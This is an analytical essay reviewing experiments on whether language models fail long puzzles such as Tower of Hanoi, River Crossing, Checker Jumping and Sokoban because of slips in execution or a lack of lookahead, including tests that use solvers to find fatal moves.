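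Someone then has to row back. If all the agents return, they have made no progress in getting across. Otherwise one complete pair must return, because the boat can't hold two pairs. That leaves at most two pairs on the far bank and at least four on the near bank. The next crossing can take one pair over, which restores the earlier position, or it can take all the agents on the near bank, but there are at least four of them and they don't fit. With five pairs, as few as three agents may remain there, so they fit and the plan works.

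With six or more pairs and a three-person boat, the starting state is a dead end. The only correct answer is that no plan exists, and Apple's checker would mark that answer as a failure, so the objection is decisive for these puzzles.

Opus and Lawsen also claim that the models received zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were impossible, but they present no answers in which a model does so. A model might equally have submitted an illegal plan and declared success. In Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, o1-preview failed to identify most of the impossible Blocksworld problems, so correct recognition shouldn't be assumed.

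Even with the impossible puzzles excluded, Claude failed River Crossing with three pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues rely on that case in their revised appendix. Opus and Lawsen had also argued in their comment that plan length is a poor measure of difficulty, because Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move while River Crossing requires a search among many options. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this contrast holds for large puzzles but not for the small ones where the models failed. River Crossing with three pairs has far fewer possibilities to search than Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

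Efimova's description of the safe positions implies at most 44 states for three pairs and a boat, whereas eight disks have $3^8 = 6{,}561$. This difference supports the appendix. But a player who knows the rule for Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search those states. Both sides are partly right, and neither plan length nor the number of states measures how hard the choices are.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included few River Crossing examples with more than two pairs. This is doubtful for three pairs, since the three-couple version appears in a collection from about the year 800, and Efimova prints a complete solution. Replacing husbands and wives with agents and actors might have made the puzzle harder to recognize, like the disguises in Mystery Blocksworld, but the experiment does not test this.

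### Shortest plans and random choices

Opus and Lawsen also object to the Blocksworld prompt, which asked for the "minimum" sequence of moves. Finding a shortest plan can be much harder than finding any plan, so a model that took the instruction seriously might spend its effort on an unnecessary task. Shojaee and colleagues' revised appendix prints the prompt without that word. A longer plan would have passed anyway, but the original wording could still have affected how the models used their tokens. (The Checker Jumping prompt contained the same word, which was harmless because all plans for a given size have the same length.)

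Randomness may also cause failures. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even if bad choices are rare, a longer answer is more likely to contain one.

To test whether random sampling caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token. The model then collapsed on smaller puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, though it had solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts with random sampling. In Blocksworld, it collapsed at four blocks, where it had solved 44.1% of its attempts before.

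These shifts may mean less than they seem to, because at temperature zero a model gives much the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, so 25 attempts amount to little more than one. A model that succeeds 18.2% of the time would fail a single attempt about four times in five. The larger puzzles provide stronger evidence, because removing the randomness did not restore any success on them.

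The paper's four-block example starts with B on A and D on C, with one empty space. The goal is a single stack in the space where A started, with the blocks ordered A, C, B, D from top to bottom. The shortest plan takes seven moves, so neither the length of the answer nor accumulated errors convincingly explains the failure.

### What a long list can show about lookahead

The token limit makes the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles impossible in this format, but the models failed well before reaching that limit. The large River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. Giving the models the standard algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not prevent their failures on it, so they probably either made mistakes in carrying out the moves or did not try to carry them out.

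The 2025 dispute over Tower of Hanoi settled very little about lookahead. Every move in the puzzle is reversible, and the alternating rule gives the next move without any need to consider later positions. A model could follow this rule perfectly for a million moves without any lookahead, and a model with excellent lookahead could still write the wrong peg at move 100. Failing to write out the long list of moves, or succeeding in writing the familiar program that generates it, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can look ahead.

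The collapse was also a poor guide to what reasoning models could do on other tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) contrasts it with the gold medals that such models won soon afterward at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article also describes Santa Fe Institute research in which models solved visual puzzles using superficial shortcuts, so success on a hard test doesn't show which method a model used any better than failure does.

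### The failures on short puzzles

Apple's results for River Crossing and Checker Jumping have received less attention than those for Tower of Hanoi, but they are more informative about planning because the answers are short. An 11-move list needs perhaps a few hundred tokens, so a model is unlikely to refuse to write it out.

The three-pair River Crossing puzzle does require a move that looks wrong. By the same argument as before, a complete pair must at some point row back, which takes two people away from the goal. In the shortest plans, this happens on the sixth crossing, and the number of people on the far bank after each crossing is 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6.

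However, Claude's first errors came as early as the fourth crossing, before the shortest plan reaches that step. These errors were also illegal moves. A player is never forced to make an illegal move, because they can always undo the last crossing, and they can avoid one just by checking who is standing on each bank.

The revised appendix includes a chain of thought that shows this kind of mistake. In the version with two pairs, Claude rejected a position because an actor was with someone else's agent, even though the actor's own agent was also there. It later accepted a plan that did leave an actor with the wrong agent. The prompt had included a correct plan for two pairs as an example of the answer format. These are failures to apply the safety rule rather than failures to look ahead, though one chain of thought can't show how common such errors were.

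Checker Jumping comes closest to a test of lookahead, because the checkers can't go back. With three checkers a side, the solution takes 15 moves. After the opening move, the player has a choice at eight positions along the way, and one of the two options is fatal each time:

| Position after a red opening | Good move | Fatal move |
|---|---|---|
| `RR_RBBB` | Blue jumps | Red slides |
| `RRBR_BB` | Blue slides | Red slides |
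| `RRBRB_B` | Red jumps | Blue slides |
| `RRB_BRB` | Red jumps | Blue slides |
| `R_BRBRB` | Red slides | Blue slides |
| `BR_RBRB` | Blue jumps | Red slides |
| `BRBR_RB` | Blue jumps | Red slides |
| `BRB_BRR` | Red jumps | Blue slides |

A player who chooses at random therefore succeeds once in 256 attempts on average. A player who jumps whenever possible and otherwise chooses at random succeeds once in four, because jumping is right at six of the eight positions. At `R_BRBRB`, both options are slides, and the game can continue for up to five more moves after the fatal one. That position tests lookahead much better than any position in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose solution takes 255 moves but involves no fatal choices.

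The models' consistent failures on puzzles of about this length could therefore reflect a lack of lookahead, but they could also come from making illegal moves or losing track of the board. Apple's published measurements don't separate these causes. The paper records where each answer first broke a rule, but a fatal move is legal, so the puzzle may have become unsolvable before that point.

With two checkers a side, for example, a model can make the puzzle unsolvable on its third move by sliding a checker to reach `RB_RB`. The model can still make two more legal moves, so Apple's program would not flag an error until move 6. An analyst who looked only at that illegal move might conclude that the model had forgotten the rules. To find the real mistake, a tester would have to run a solver on every position in the answer, which is easy for a puzzle this small.

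## Separating the plan from its execution

Running a solver over a finished answer shows which move made the puzzle unsolvable, but not whether the model chose badly or tracked the board incorrectly. Researchers can narrow down the cause by removing part of the model's work. If the model still fails, that part was not the only cause.

| Change to the test | What the model no longer has to do | What remains |
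|---|---|---|
| Supply the plan or a rule for finding it | Work out what to do | Following it without slips |
| Ask for a few moves at a time | Write a very long answer | Choosing moves, and tracking the board if nobody shows it |
| Show the state after each move | Remember where everything is | Choosing moves |
| Keep the bookkeeping outside the model | Remember which parts of the task are unfinished | Getting each single step right |

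Most experiments combine several of these changes, so it matters which ones a given test includes.

### Following a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied the plan by naming one or more words, and the model only had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total.

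The larger Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, open models from Alibaba and Google, almost always got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, which means it made a mistake on at least 4.5% of turns on average.

To find out why accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that point when the record had no errors, but errors still lowered their accuracy. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One mistake can therefore make another more likely, at least in a model that answers without reasoning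 first.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without writing out their working, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 additions, and Gemini's about one in 540.

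GPT-5's 2,176 additions slightly exceed the 2,047 moves needed to solve an eleven-disk Tower of Hanoi, but the tasks are not equivalent. Numbers can be added in any order without changing the sum, and a wrong total never makes the next addition illegal.

The experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when there is nothing to plan. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models in Apple's test also failed at execution, since they followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. That explanation is plausible for Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't work for River Crossing, where Claude's first error could come at move 4.

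### Tower of Hanoi in stages

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested whether long answers caused the Tower of Hanoi failures. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, then started the next request from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

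This is good evidence against the output limit as the main cause. It also counts against Chan's explanation that models give up when they see how much they would have to write, because each request was short. However, Gemini used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, so it may still have reacted to the size of the whole task.

The experiment doesn't rule out execution errors as the cause of failure, because a mistake at any stage still spoiled the attempt. With eight disks, even a model that gets 99% of moves right would fail all ten attempts almost half the time. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle, but their results would look much the same if Gemini knew the method and got about one move in a hundred wrong.

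They also had two copies of the model take turns proposing moves. Performance got worse, with failures starting at four disks. The pair rarely made illegal moves, but in most trials they went back and forth between positions without finishing. Each copy had to infer the current position from its partner's latest moves, so this version restored some of the state tracking that the other version had removed. Still, a model that has only lost track of the disks should soon attempt an illegal move, so the endless legal moves look more like a failure to choose a direction.

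### River Crossing without the impossible puzzles

The same study repeated River Crossing with only solvable puzzles, using up to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four people. Gemini reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. One pair can ferry all the others in 197 crossings, so the plan is long but repetitive.

Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, even though that puzzle can be solved in as few as 11 crossings. In one solution, three actors are alone on the far bank when their three agents join them. A complete pair then rows back, and the three agents now on the near bank must cross together. Very few other arrangements are safe. Gemini also used the most tokens on this puzzle and the similar one with four pairs.

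Slips can't easily explain this pattern, since a model that slips at a steady rate should find 197 crossings much harder than 11. The number and difficulty of the choices seem to matter more here than length. (The paper's own explanation is partly confused. It describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having many solutions, when by its own criterion they have none.)

The result also limits what we can conclude about reasoning models in general from Apple's River Crossing scores. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's success doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a different model, failed with three pairs.

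### A board that updates after every move

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) relieved the models of state tracking as well. It connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that simulated a Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. The model named two pegs, and the program moved the top disk, or refused if the move was illegal, and reported the new position. The model also saw the full history of its moves.

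Both models collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole plan in one answer, although one might expect this to be much easier than writing 255 moves blind. They got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and repeating what they had done there. With eight disks, about 40% of continuations from a revisited position were repeats.

The researchers also compared the models' moves with those of an optimal player and a random player in the same positions. With more disks, the models' choices became less like either player's, and the models kept repeating moves where a random player would eventually try something else.

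Isolated slips can't account for these failures. The program blocked illegal moves, and the player can undo every legal one, so a model that usually chose well would lose only a few moves to each mistake. It wouldn't have needed to plan, because it could follow the alternating rule by knowing only the last two moves, which show whether it is the small disk's turn and which way that disk is going.

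There are three reasons to be careful with this result, though. The researchers ran each setting only once. They used only the non-reasoning versions of the two models in the interactive test, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models. The full history may also have made the players do worse. Sinha and colleagues found that models that don't write out their reasoning make more errors after seeing their own errors, and a player stuck in a loop sees more and more of them.

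A model may also score well in the single-answer version by relying on memory. Su and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce a familiar sequence of moves in one go without working out what each position requires. Having it choose a move from an unfamiliar position midway through the puzzle removes that advantage.

### One call per move, with a vote

A tester can remove the history by making a separate model call for every move. Each call gives the model the rule and the current position, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, call this atomic decomposition. They describe the system that Meyerson and colleagues used for twenty disks as very similar, but with a filter for suspicious answers and a vote that continues until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes.

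Some arithmetic shows why voting makes such long runs possible. Suppose each call is independently right with probability $p$, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

If $p = 0.99$, a million-move run without voting has practically no chance of success. With a margin of three, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 votes, and the system completes all 1,048,575 moves about 34% of the time. With a margin of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million votes, and the run succeeds about 99% of the time. A margin of four requires only slightly more than four calls per move, because most votes are unanimous.

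But when $p$ is below one half, a larger margin makes the right answer less likely to win. If a call is right only 40% of the time, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with a margin of three and 12% with a margin of five. A single move with $p$ this low is enough to stop the whole run.

Pushkin and Abbé found such moves in Checker Jumping. They tested several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on low reasoning settings, with the solution strategy in the prompt. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. By the formula above, it would solve the 12-disk puzzle about 98% of the time with a margin of five, even if its error rate were 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping, errors were very rare on most moves, but on a few moves o4-mini (with 12 or more checkers a side) and GPT-5.2 (with 15) were wrong more than half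 the time.

Checker Jumping with fifteen checkers a side takes 255 moves, as many as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The average error rate can be a poor guide to whether a long run will succeed, because success depends on the worst step.

Most Checker Jumping errors came from copying out the new board, and the hard moves were not the ones that call for foresight. When a red checker joined a long row of red ones, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. With 32 votes per step, o4-mini did hardly better when it was given the move and only had to write the resulting board. Different models also had trouble with different positions, which would be unexpected if those positions were inherently difficult.

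In Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, most errors came from choosing the wrong move, and copying was easy. The researchers suggest that copying was easy because every disk has its own number. They propose numbering the checkers too, but haven't tested it.

The copying mistakes were fatal only because the next call received the board that the model had written, so a missing checker stayed missing. If a program had updated the board, as in Su and colleagues' experiment, the same mistakes would have done no harm.

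### How LEAD gets past the hardest steps

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition). The system samples the model's next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the previous one. The system discards any continuation that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the next step by a vote among the rest, with a margin of three.

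This helps because a step that is hard at the beginning of an answer can be easy in the middle of one. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when its answer started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

For o4-mini, the success rates over complete games were:

| Method | 11 checkers a side | 12 checkers a side |
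|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

LEAD also solved 76% of games with 13 a side. Shortening the continuations to stop at the move in question reduced this to 28%. The method uses about 7 million tokens for a 195-move game, compared with 460,000 for single calls.

In LEAD, the model already has a rule that gives it a good move, and writing out eight moves makes it more likely to notice or avoid a copying error. Despite its name, LEAD doesn't show that a model can look ahead by weighing where different moves would lead.

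### Tracing Tower of Hanoi errors to arithmetic

In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) moved the bookkeeping out of the model. They trained a small language model from scratch to carry out single instructions from the standard method for Tower of Hanoi. For example, the instruction "move a tower of three from A to C" becomes three instructions: move a tower of two to B, move disk 3 to C, and move the tower of two to C.

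An external memory stored these instructions in numbered slots. On each call, the model received one instruction, wrote any new instructions and gave the number of the slot to read next. Its input never included the whole plan, or the positions of the disks, because this method doesn't need the positions.

The researchers trained the model on puzzles with 1 to 15 disks but withheld some of the individual steps. When they withheld 5% of the steps, the model solved 92% of the puzzles on average. This dropped to 70% with 35% withheld and 41% with half withheld. Most failures occurred at disk or slot numbers that the model hadn't seen in training, and it had usually miscalculated the next slot number. When the researchers handled this arithmetic separately, the model solved puzzles of every size after training on much less data.

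Another version needed no slot numbers. It kept the instructions in a stack, where the model always took the top one and put new ones on top. After training with 15% of the distinct steps withheld, it solved every puzzle from 1 to 20 disks. This is less surprising than the length of the plans suggests, because the million-move solution for 20 disks repeats at most 240 different instructions. Each disk has at most six ways to assign the pegs in a tower instruction and six possible single moves.

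The experiment identifies the cause of the errors more convincingly than most, because removing the suspected cause removed the failures. But the finding covers only one specially trained model that had to calculate addresses. Claude and DeepSeek had no numbered slots to manage in Apple's test, so their errors may have a different cause.

External bookkeeping also can't help a model that gets individual steps wrong. Futuhi and Sturtevant used the same kind of stack for a systematic search through mazes, and their small model failed only one of 450 searches. In the same role, Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model about 778 times as large, completed none of its test searches and usually made a mistake at the first step.

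### Committing to several moves at once

Asking a model for one move at a time is slow and costly, so agents often commit to several moves before looking at the board again. Li and colleagues studied this in Sokoban and in a sliding puzzle, where the player shifts numbered tiles into an empty space and can always shift them back. A program carried out each batch of moves before showing the model a new picture.

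In both puzzles, longer batches were less likely to stay on a shortest path to the solution. The drop was steeper than it would have been if each move in a batch had the same independent chance of being right as a single move. The model has to predict the result of each move to plan the next, so an early misprediction leads to errors in the rest of the batch.

The effect of a mistake depends on whether the puzzle is reversible. In the Sokoban game with the miscounted push, the level had been solvable in ten moves, but the model used its five remaining turns in a position it could no longer win. In the sliding puzzle, a bad batch of moves only takes the player farther from the goal and can be undone, although many failed attempts ended farther away than they had started.

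The success rates don't measure this difference cleanly, because the researchers limited the number of batches to 6 in Sokoban and 15 in the sliding puzzle. A Sokoban player who looked after every move therefore got only six moves in total, which isn't enough for the ten-move example. These are some of the results for models without special training, which could also choose a batch size of 1, 2, 4 or 8 each time:

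| Puzzle and model | 1 move | 2 moves | 4 moves | 8 moves | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 17.2% | 32.8% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Sokoban, Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 12.5% | 26.6% | 31.2% | 34.4% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 21.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Sliding puzzle, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0% | 4.7% | 34.4% | 53.1% | 21.9% |
| Sliding puzzle, GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10.9% | 28.1% | 17.2% | 26.6% |

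The first column mostly reflects the limit rather than any harm from looking at the board. The drops from four moves per batch to eight are better evidence that committing to moves in advance hurts performance, since the models did worse even though the longer batches allowed more moves. These drops occurred in both the irreversible and the reversible puzzle.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, PACE, to choose its own batch size. In the sliding puzzle, it solved 60.9% of the test puzzles, compared with 45.3% for the best fixed size, three. In Sokoban, it solved 35.9%, compared with 32.8% for the best fixed size, eight. All these percentages are multiples of 1/64, so the Sokoban gain is apparently two levels out of 64.

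PACE committed to eight moves in 62% of its Sokoban decisions but only 11% of its sliding-puzzle decisions, even though mistakes can be permanent only in Sokoban. This is probably because Sokoban had a tighter limit on how often the player could look. A better test of caution would limit the total number of moves and allow unlimited looks.

### Slips or poor choices?

The evidence that failures come from slips in execution is strongest where the model has a rule to follow. Models make mistakes in long sums, which require no planning, and a vote at every move is enough to complete a Tower of Hanoi with a million moves. The hardest steps in Checker Jumping were copying problems. Slips are therefore enough to explain failures when a model lists many Tower of Hanoi moves in a single answer, though they may not be the only cause.

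Models make poor choices when they have to plan the moves themselves. Su and colleagues' models went in loops even though they were given the board, and Gemini had more trouble with a short, tightly constrained River Crossing puzzle than with a long, easy one. I would not put much weight on the loops alone, because the study used single runs and no reasoning models, but execution errors alone don't explain either result.

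The two groups of experiments also differ in whether the prompt contained a strategy. Running the same model on Su and colleagues' board with and without the alternating rule would distinguish between the explanations. If the loops disappeared when the model was given the rule, the problem would be choosing moves. If they remained, the problem would be following instructions.

Perfect execution of a supplied rule, however, is no evidence of lookahead, because whoever wrote the rule has already done the looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé's prompt for Checker Jumping shows this clearly. It lists three patterns that make the game unsolvable, with exceptions for checkers that have already reached their final places, and tells the model to avoid any move that creates one. The three fatal moves with two checkers a side each produce one of these patterns:

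| Position after the fatal move | Pattern on the list |
|---|---|
| `_RRBB` | `_RR` |
| `RB_RB` | `B_R` |
| `RBB_R` | `BB_` |

With the list, a player can see that `RB_RB` is lost by comparing the new board with three short patterns instead of thinking three moves ahead. Futuhi and Sturtevant's model goes further and solves the Tower of Hanoi without any information about where the disks are.

A test of lookahead could keep the separate calls and leave out the list. A program would update the board and show the model the two legal moves at each of the eight positions where a three-a-side game offers a fatal choice. Copying errors and illegal moves could no longer cause failures, and a guess at each position would be right half the time. A model that had memorized the recipe of alternating runs could still pass, so the tester would also need a puzzle without a known recipe.

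## Finding the move that loses a Sokoban level

Sokoban has no known recipe that a model could memorize. On a small board, a solver can determine whether a push made the level unsolvable, so a tester can find the push that lost a level. Zhang and colleagues built GridProbe, a Sokoban test published in November 2026, around this kind of scoring.

### Replaying the answer with a solver

A program carries out the model's moves on its own copy of the board:

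1. Look for a list of moves in the answer. If there is none, label the attempt "no valid plan".
2. Make the moves one at a time. A move into a wall, or into a box that cannot move, changes nothing but still counts.
3. Stop if every box is on a goal, and label the attempt "solved".
4. After every other push, run the solver from the new position. If it proves that no plan exists, record the push, label the attempt "deadlock" and stop.
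5. If the moves run out, label the attempt "unfinished", or "no push" if the player never moved a box.

GridProbe allows three times as many moves as a reference plan that solves the level with the fewest possible pushes. The solver ignores this limit, so a position counts as lost only if no number of moves could solve it.

Illegal moves need a separate record. GridProbe continues after an illegal move, but the board may then differ from the one the model planned for, so a push that was safe in the plan may be fatal on the real board. A fatal push that follows an illegal move is therefore weak evidence of bad planning. This matters for weak models. More than a third of the moves in plans by the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct ran into a wall or an immovable box.

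Even when an answer contains no illegal moves, a fatal push may be a mistake in writing out the plan rather than in the plan itself. On the small board in the first section, a model that planned perfectly but left out the first word of its answer would begin with the fatal left push.

### How a program recognizes a dead end

Searching every continuation after every push is slow, so solvers first apply faster tests. Corners are the easiest to check. According to the exact rule in Veger (2011), a box on a non-goal square is stuck if the square has walls on two adjacent sides.

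Walls take slightly more work, because a box beside a wall can still slide along it. The solver in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* works backward, pulling an imaginary box away from each goal. If the box can never arrive at a square this way, no push sequence leads from that square to a goal. In this room, x marks the nine squares that the imaginary box never reaches:

```
#######
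#xxxxx#
#x   x#
#x . x#
#######
```

Four of the nine squares marked x are corners, and the other five are beside a wall with no goal along it. A solver can compute this map once, before play begins, and reject any push that moves a box onto an x.

A program has to check after every push whether boxes are blocking each other, since this depends on where the other boxes are. It checks whether the pushed box can still move vertically or horizontally. A wall on either side rules out movement along that line, and so does a neighboring box that is itself stuck. While checking the neighbor, the program treats the first box as a wall so that it doesn't check the same boxes endlessly. Two boxes side by side under a wall are both stuck, and if either is off a goal, the level is lost. According to the guide to dead ends that comes with JSoko, a Sokoban program, stuck boxes that are all on goals do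 no harm themselves but may cut off another box from its goal.

Some lost positions pass all these tests:

```
before         after
#########      #########
####    #      ####    #
#    $@.#      #   $@ .#
####    #      ####    #
#########      #########
```

Before the push, the player could walk around to the left of the box and push it right twice. Afterward, the box blocks the entrance to the corridor, and the player would have to be inside the corridor to push it back out. The backward test allows this square because a player already in the corridor could push the box from there to the goal. The box is not stuck either, since the player can push it up, down or left.

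The solver learns that the level is lost only by following these pushes. Pushing the box up or down leads to a corner, and pushing it left moves it deeper into the corridor until it reaches the end. This search ends after three box positions. A ten-by-ten board has up to 64 floor squares inside its outer wall, so three boxes and a player have up to about 2.5 million states, which is still manageable. With the 78 boxes in the largest of Corrêa and colleagues' Sokoban tasks, a search might not finish, and the tester would need an extra label for undecided positions.

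Sokoban is hard largely because dead ends are hard to recognize. In *Towards deadlock free Sokoban*, Cazenave and Jouandeau compute a table of lost patterns for each level. With these tables, a greedy search solved levels that a more systematic search could not. A player who always knew which positions were lost would need much less foresight.

### GridProbe's levels and earlier tests

GridProbe has 225 levels, 25 for each combination of board size (6, 8 or 10 squares a side) and number of boxes (one, two or three). The reference plans take between 2 and 67 moves, with a median of 19, and the median level needs six pushes. Every board comes as an image and as a text grid with the same information.

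Four shorter tests cover skills that a player needs before planning can succeed:

- **Recognition:** name the object on a marked square.
- **Location:** give the row and column of a marked square.
- **Single moves:** say whether a move is a walk, a push or one of three kinds of blocked move.
- **Tracking:** give the player's position after each of 5 to 20 moves.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows results for three of them, listing the percentage correct or solved first from text and then from images. In the interactive version, the model gives up to three moves per turn and then sees the new board.

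| Test | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 98.3 / 94.3 | 99.6 / 100 | 75.8 / 44.2 |
| Location | 99.2 / 89.7 | 100 / 97.0 | 83.3 / 23.3 |
| Single moves | 98.2 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 81.0 / 50.0 |
| Tracking | 86.7 / 87.9 | 99.2 / 100 | 60.4 / 43.1 |
| Levels, single-turn | 66.2 / 61.8 | 80.0 / 82.2 | 8.9 / 1.3 |
| Levels, interactive | 85.3 / 81.3 | 84.0 / 87.1 | 32.4 / 5.8 |

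GPT-6.1 gained about 19 points from seeing the board again, and Gemini gained four or five. This fits the tracking scores, since an updated board helps most when a model tends to lose track of the position. The two models did about equally well in the interactive version.

Adding boxes lowered GPT-6.1's single-turn results more when the levels were given as images than as text. From images, it solved 59 of the 75 one-box levels, 46 two-box levels and 34 three-box levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to planning, but GPT-6.1's tracking is also imperfect. Only 22 of its 76 failed single-turn plans from text ended in a dead end.

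### What remains when the model can see the board

The two strongest models lose in a completely different way in the interactive version. Each row below covers the same 225 levels, and "other" includes unfinished attempts and answers without a valid plan.

| Model and input | Single-turn: solved | Dead end | Other | Interactive: solved | Dead end | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, text | 149 | 22 | 54 | 192 | 31 | 2 |
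| GPT-6.1, image | 139 | 37 | 49 | 183 | 40 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, text | 180 | 15 | 30 | 189 | 33 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, image | 185 | 11 | 29 | 196 | 27 | 2 |

In total, the other failures fell from 162 to 9, while dead ends rose from 85 to 131. A model that sees the board can correct a miscounted walk or extend a plan that stops too soon, and the game then continues until the model wins or makes a fatal push. Some of the extra dead ends probably come from games that would otherwise have failed earlier for a different reason. Models may also think less carefully when they have to produce only three moves.

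Of the 140 interactive failures, 131 were dead ends, and the models that made these fatal pushes had done well on the earlier tests. This is clearer for Gemini, which made no mistakes on the single-move questions and almost none in tracking, yet lost 33 text levels to fatal pushes. The obvious explanation is that it failed to foresee the consequences of a push, since it could read the board and apply the rules.

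The share of dead ends is weaker evidence of a planning problem than it looks, though. With a generous move limit and a fresh view of the board, there are few other ways to lose, and a player with quite different problems can also reach a dead end. Zhang and colleagues also diagnose a planning problem by ruling out trouble with rules and images, but their earlier tests are limited. The two models answered the single-move and tracking questions only on the two smaller board sizes, and the tracking questions score the player's position but not the boxes'.

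A model could also miscount within a three-move turn. If miscounting caused most of the fatal pushes, the models should solve fewer levels when turns are longer. But with up to five or seven moves per turn, the two models still solved between 81% and 92% of the levels, with no consistent decline. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models could give fewer moves than the limit.

The kind of dead end would help to settle the matter. In GPT-6.1's single-turn plans, the solver sorted the fatal pushes as follows:

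| How the level was lost | From text | From images |
|---|---|---|
| Box in a corner | 7 | 13 |
| Box against a wall with no reachable goal | 10 | 11 |
| Boxes blocking each other | 1 | 3 |
| Only a full search shows it | 4 | 10 |

Most of these pushes break simple rules. GPT-6.1 surely knows that a box in a corner is stuck, so it may have lost track of the board in some of these cases. Zhang and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the interactive games, where it would be more informative. Pushing a box into a corner just after seeing the board would suggest that the model did not check the next position, while a loss that only a full search reveals would suggest that it did not look far enough ahead.

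The models avoid most fatal moves but miss some, so their dead ends don't show that they cannot look ahead. Gemini reached 33 dead ends in 225 text games. At about six pushes per level, that is roughly one fatal push in forty.

### The same games without boxes

In GridProbe's reversible maze, the player only has to reach an exit. In the interactive version, GPT-6.1 scored higher with images (99.6%) than with text (96.4%), and Gemini solved every maze in both formats.

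These scores show that the two models can work with this kind of board and find their way across it over many turns. They don't measure how much harm irreversible moves do, because the mazes are easier in other ways:

| | Sokoban | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the reference plan | 2–67 | 2–17 |
| What changes during play | Player and up to three boxes | Player only |
| Solved by random moves, interactive | 0.5% | 7.1% |
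| Dead ends | Yes | None |

Sokoban would be harder than this maze even if the player could pull boxes, because the player would still have to choose which box to move first.

The records of how the Sokoban games ended are better evidence. If GPT-6.1 and Gemini had recovered from every dead end, they would have solved about 99% of the levels, close to their maze scores. That is an upper limit, since a player who can undo a bad push may make another or run out of moves. Still, nearly all the levels they failed in the interactive version ended in dead ends, whatever caused the fatal pushes.

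### When the model misreads the board

A count of fatal pushes can be misleading when a model often pushes no boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model, solved 20 levels when it read the board as text and 3 when it saw an image. Yet its single-turn plans ended in a dead end on 82 levels from text and only 46 from images. On 85 of the image levels it never pushed a box, so it could not make a fatal push.

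The model's trouble locating squares in images explains why. In 78% of its wrong answers about single moves from images, the model also had the player starting on the wrong square. Printing row and column numbers around the image raised location accuracy from 23.3% to 75.4% and interactive success from 5.8% to 18.7%. These labels add no information about the puzzle, so misreading the image must have caused many of the failures.

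Misreading the image can also cause fatal pushes directly. On four levels that the model solved from text, its plan from the image led to a dead end. In three of these, the first push put a box against a wall with no goal along it. A solver would label these attempts the same way it labels a failure to look ahead.

To check the diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues trained only the part of the model that processes images, using questions about what was on the board and where. Interactive success from images rose to 20.4%. Training on solved levels did not help. Dead ends hardly changed, from 157 levels to 155, because the model now reached the boxes more often and then pushed some of them wrongly. Reading the board was this model's first obstacle, but it also had trouble planning.

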